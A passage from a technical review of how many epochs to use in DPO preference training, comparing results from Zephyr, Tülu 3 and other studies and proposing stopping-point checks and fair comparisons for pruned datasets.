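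The loss can't prevent this drift. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, which the reference model finds equally likely, and the dataset contains one pair in which A is preferred to B and another in which B is preferred to A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B have equal probability, so a model that gives them 50% each has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and gives 98% to the third response, which nobody has rated.

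### Four experiments from 2023 and 2024

The case for several epochs comes mainly from *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023). They trained Mistral 7B with one epoch of SFT and then with DPO on UltraFeedback, using a β of 0.1 and a peak learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. Training accuracy was perfect after one epoch of DPO, which they interpreted as strong overfitting, but chat scores kept rising in later epochs.

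| Model | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, one epoch | 6.64 | 85.65 |
| SFT, then one epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07 |
| SFT, then three epochs of DPO | 7.34 | 90.60 |

Nearly all of the AlpacaEval gain came after the model had fitted its training set. But this was the early version of AlpacaEval, with a weak baseline and no correction for length, so some of the later gain may come from longer answers. GPT-4, which judges AlpacaEval, had also rated the training pairs. When SFT had lasted more than one epoch, longer DPO lowered the scores.

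In *Suppressing Pink Elephants with Direct Principle Feedback*, Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of epochs on a single skill by teaching a 7B chat model to avoid any topic that its instructions rule out. In each pair, the rejected response mentions the forbidden topic, and the chosen one is a revision that a language model wrote to remove it. The dataset had 162,000 conversations, and β was 0.5. The success rate on validation conversations, whose topics didn't appear in training, rose from 65.6% before DPO to 80.2% after one epoch, 81.2% after two and 82.8% after three.

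The first epoch therefore supplied 14.6 of the 17.2 points. With roughly 3,200 validation conversations, each rate has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the gain from two further epochs is probably real but small. Castricato and colleagues kept the one-epoch model because they wanted it to stay useful for ordinary chat. Its scores changed little on MT-Bench and four knowledge and reasoning tests. They don't report these scores for the three-epoch model, so the harm they wanted to avoid is a reasonable guess.

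Lambert and colleagues, the Tülu 3 team, got the opposite result from Zephyr's. They trained an early 8B checkpoint on UltraFeedback with length-normalized DPO and a batch size of 32, then averaged its scores across a broad set of development benchmarks.

| Learning rate | β | Epochs | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO (SFT model) | – | – | 55.7 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 1 | 57.3 |
| 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 56.1 |
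| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 | 3 | 55.7 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 10 | 3 | 55.2 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 | 3 | 53.4 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 | 3 | 46.8 |

With the other settings unchanged, training for three epochs instead of one lowered the score by 3.9 points and left the model worse than before DPO. Cutting the learning rate to a fifth recovered most of the drop, and so did raising β. Among the four runs at the higher learning rate, a larger β always gave a higher score. Overtraining would produce this pattern, since a larger β keeps the model closer to its reference. None of the three-epoch runs scored as high as the one-epoch run, and the final Tülu 3 recipe uses one epoch.

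Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured how performance changed within the first epoch. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses with seven values of β each, and used GPT-4 to judge checkpoints along the way. In the runs with weak constraints, which allow the model to drift far, the win rate peaked after a quarter of the epoch and then fell while the KL divergence kept growing. (One caption in the appendix instead links the early decline to a low KL budget, which contradicts the main text and is probably a mistake.) The 1B model started to decline almost immediately, and the 6.9B model was more resistant.

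Each win rate comes from 256 prompts and has a standard error of about 3 points, so a single small decline could be noise. But the decline recurred across model sizes and losses. In a separate test with Gemma 2 2B on the Anthropic data, win rates also fell when the model drifted too far. The result is consistent with Deng and colleagues' summarization experiment, where a small random subset gave a better model than the full set.

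### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Most later experiments varied something other than the number of passes, but two of the 2025 selection studies offer evidence on it. Deng and colleagues avoided garbled text at a low β by stopping after one epoch on large-margin pairs. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues' test, longer training eventually raised the test loss for the high-influence pairs but not for the middle group. The right number of passes therefore depends on which pairs remain after selection, and a narrower set probably needs to be trained on for fewer.

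Choosing the stopping point by win rate alone is risky, because in 2026 Oh and colleagues saw a model collapse, keeping a high win rate while its answers shrank to nothing. Copying an epoch count from a published recipe is also risky, because Mahadik and colleagues found that the best settings don't carry over reliably between datasets.

### Why the results disagree

The number of epochs is one of several settings that determine how far the model moves. In reinforcement learning, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimizing against an imperfect reward model first improves and then damages performance. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people to see the true effect. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues fitted a curve from that work to their DPO win rates:

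$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\Vert\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

Here a and b are constants fitted to the data, and the score peaks at a distance of d = e^(a/b − 1). The curve had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as this curve. The evidence for a peak is therefore stronger than the evidence for this formula.

More epochs, a higher learning rate and a smaller β all tend to increase d. Another epoch helps a run that ends before the peak but hurts one that ends after it. Dataset size matters because it sets the number of updates per epoch.

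| Experiment | Updates per epoch | β | Test | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tunstall and colleagues | About 2,000 | 0.1 | Two chat benchmarks | Higher scores up to three epochs |
| Castricato and colleagues | About 2,400 | 0.5 | One trained skill | Small gains up to three epochs |
| Lambert and colleagues | About 2,000 | 5, length-normalized | Broad average | Three epochs worse than one |
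| Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues | About 720 | Seven values | Summaries | Peak at a quarter of an epoch for weak constraints |

In the Rafailov, Chittepu experiment, the win rate peaked after a quarter of an epoch, or about 180 updates, soon after the learning rate finished warming up at update 150. The paper describes no learning rate decay after warmup, whereas the Zephyr and Tülu 3 runs lowered the learning rate steadily until the end of training, which limits the damage from late updates.

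Distance doesn't explain everything, because the Tülu 3 team also ran plain DPO with Zephyr's dataset, epochs, learning rate, β and batch size, and the result scored half a point below the SFT model. The remaining differences are the starting model and the test. Tülu 3's SFT model was trained on a large, carefully chosen mix of data, and its average score includes mathematics, code and knowledge, where chat preferences teach less. Zephyr's main evidence for longer training was chat scores. The Tülu 3 team didn't run plain DPO for one epoch, so it's unclear whether the extra epochs or DPO itself caused the shortfall.

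Narrow tests make long training look better for a similar reason. In Castricato and colleagues' experiments, extra epochs kept improving the one skill that every pair trained. A benchmark average also includes skills that the pairs don't train, and drift can damage those while the target score is still rising.

The best number of passes may also depend on the source of the responses. In Yan and colleagues' experiments on mathematics, the rejected responses lost probability most slowly when the model being trained had written both responses in each pair. A 13B model trained on such pairs gave fully correct answers 37.1% of the time, compared with 32.2% before DPO and 26.8% after training on pairs from other sources. The difference was much smaller for the 33B model. If the slower decline delays overtraining, a model's own responses should allow more passes, which would fit the six epochs that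 Kutalev and Markoff used on their 11,000 pairs. None of these studies varied the number of epochs and the source of the responses together.

### Equal epochs and equal updates

A pruned set has fewer batches per epoch than the full set, so a model trained on it for the same number of epochs gets fewer updates. If training on the full set overtrains the model, the pruned set can give a better result just because training ended sooner, even if the pruning rule is useless.

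Matching the updates instead means showing the model each remaining pair more often, which can overfit the smaller set. Neither comparison is sufficient alone. For 60,000 pairs, a rule that keeps 60% of them, and a batch size of 32, a fair test needs these runs:

| Run | Pairs | Epochs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set | 60,000 | 2 | 3,750 |
| Full set, shortened | 60,000 | 1.2 | 2,250 |
| Random subset | 36,000 | 2 | 2,250 |
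| Pruned set | 36,000 | 2 | 2,250 |
| Pruned set, extended | 36,000 | 3.3 | 3,750 |

If the pruned set beats the full set but only matches the shortened run, the gain came from stopping earlier. If the pruned set also beats the random subset, the choice of pairs helped. The extended run shows whether training longer on the pruned set improves the result further.

### Finding the stopping point

1. Hold out about 1,000 pairs, keeping near-duplicate prompts together. Draw another 1,000 pairs at random from the training data and score both samples at every checkpoint. The gap between them measures memorization more cleanly than the logged training accuracy.
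2. For both samples, record the loss, the accuracy, the average margin, and the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses separately.
3. Save a checkpoint every quarter of an epoch. Have each one answer about 500 development prompts, and record its win rate over the SFT model, the average length of its answers, and their average log-probability under the current model minus that under the reference model. This last number estimates the KL divergence.
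4. Run at least two guard benchmarks, such as GSM8K and IFEval. Kutalev and Markoff did something similar in reinforcement learning, where they tracked GSM8K, MMLU and a coding test during training and watched for a decline.
5. Stop if a guard score falls beyond a limit set in advance, or if the win rate hasn't improved over two checkpoints. Among checkpoints within one standard error of the best (about 2 points on 500 prompts), take the earliest.
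6. Retrain with the learning-rate schedule ending at that point, because a checkpoint from the middle of a long run still has a high learning rate. Score the result on fresh prompts, since picking the best of many checkpoints inflates its score.

If performance peaks well before the end of the first epoch, the team should lower the learning rate or raise β before concluding that it has too much data.

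Perfect training accuracy alone is a harmless sign of overfitting, as Zephyr showed. A rising held-out loss is ambiguous, because the loss can rise when the margins grow even if the ranking stays the same. Suppose a model ranks 65% of held-out pairs correctly and every margin has the same size. The loss is lowest, at 0.65, when that size is about 0.6, and it climbs to 1.10 if the margins grow to 3. In the LIONs experiments, training longer on the same 10,000 pairs doubled the held-out loss but still raised the win rate. Rafailov and colleagues likewise found no useful relationship between win rate and either training loss or the margin's accuracy among models of the same size.

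Falling held-out accuracy is more worrying, as are answers that keep getting longer without a gain in length-controlled win rate. Lower guard scores, repetition and empty answers are reasons to go back to an earlier checkpoint at once.

### Another epoch or new prompts

Another pass over the data costs far less than new labels. At the speed of the 8B Tülu 3 run, a pass over 10,000 pairs takes about three GPU-hours, or $9 at $3 per GPU-hour, while 10,000 human labels at $1 each cost $10,000. Small datasets often need extra passes because one pass over 10,000 pairs at a batch size of 32 gives only about 310 updates.

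A team can measure the value of new prompts with data it already has. If it has 20,000 pairs with unique prompts, it can train for two epochs on a random 10,000 and for one epoch on all 20,000. Both runs take 625 updates, so any difference beyond the noise between seeds comes from the variety of prompts. If the larger set gives better results by more than that noise, new prompts are worth buying. If the results are about the same, the team can use the stopping test alone to choose between one epoch and two.

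The Tülu 3 recipe added new preference pairs instead of making more passes over UltraFeedback's 64,000. One epoch on its final 8B mix takes about 2,100 updates at a batch size of 128. Its best UltraFeedback run took almost the same number at a batch size of 32, so each update on the final mix averages across four times as many pairs.
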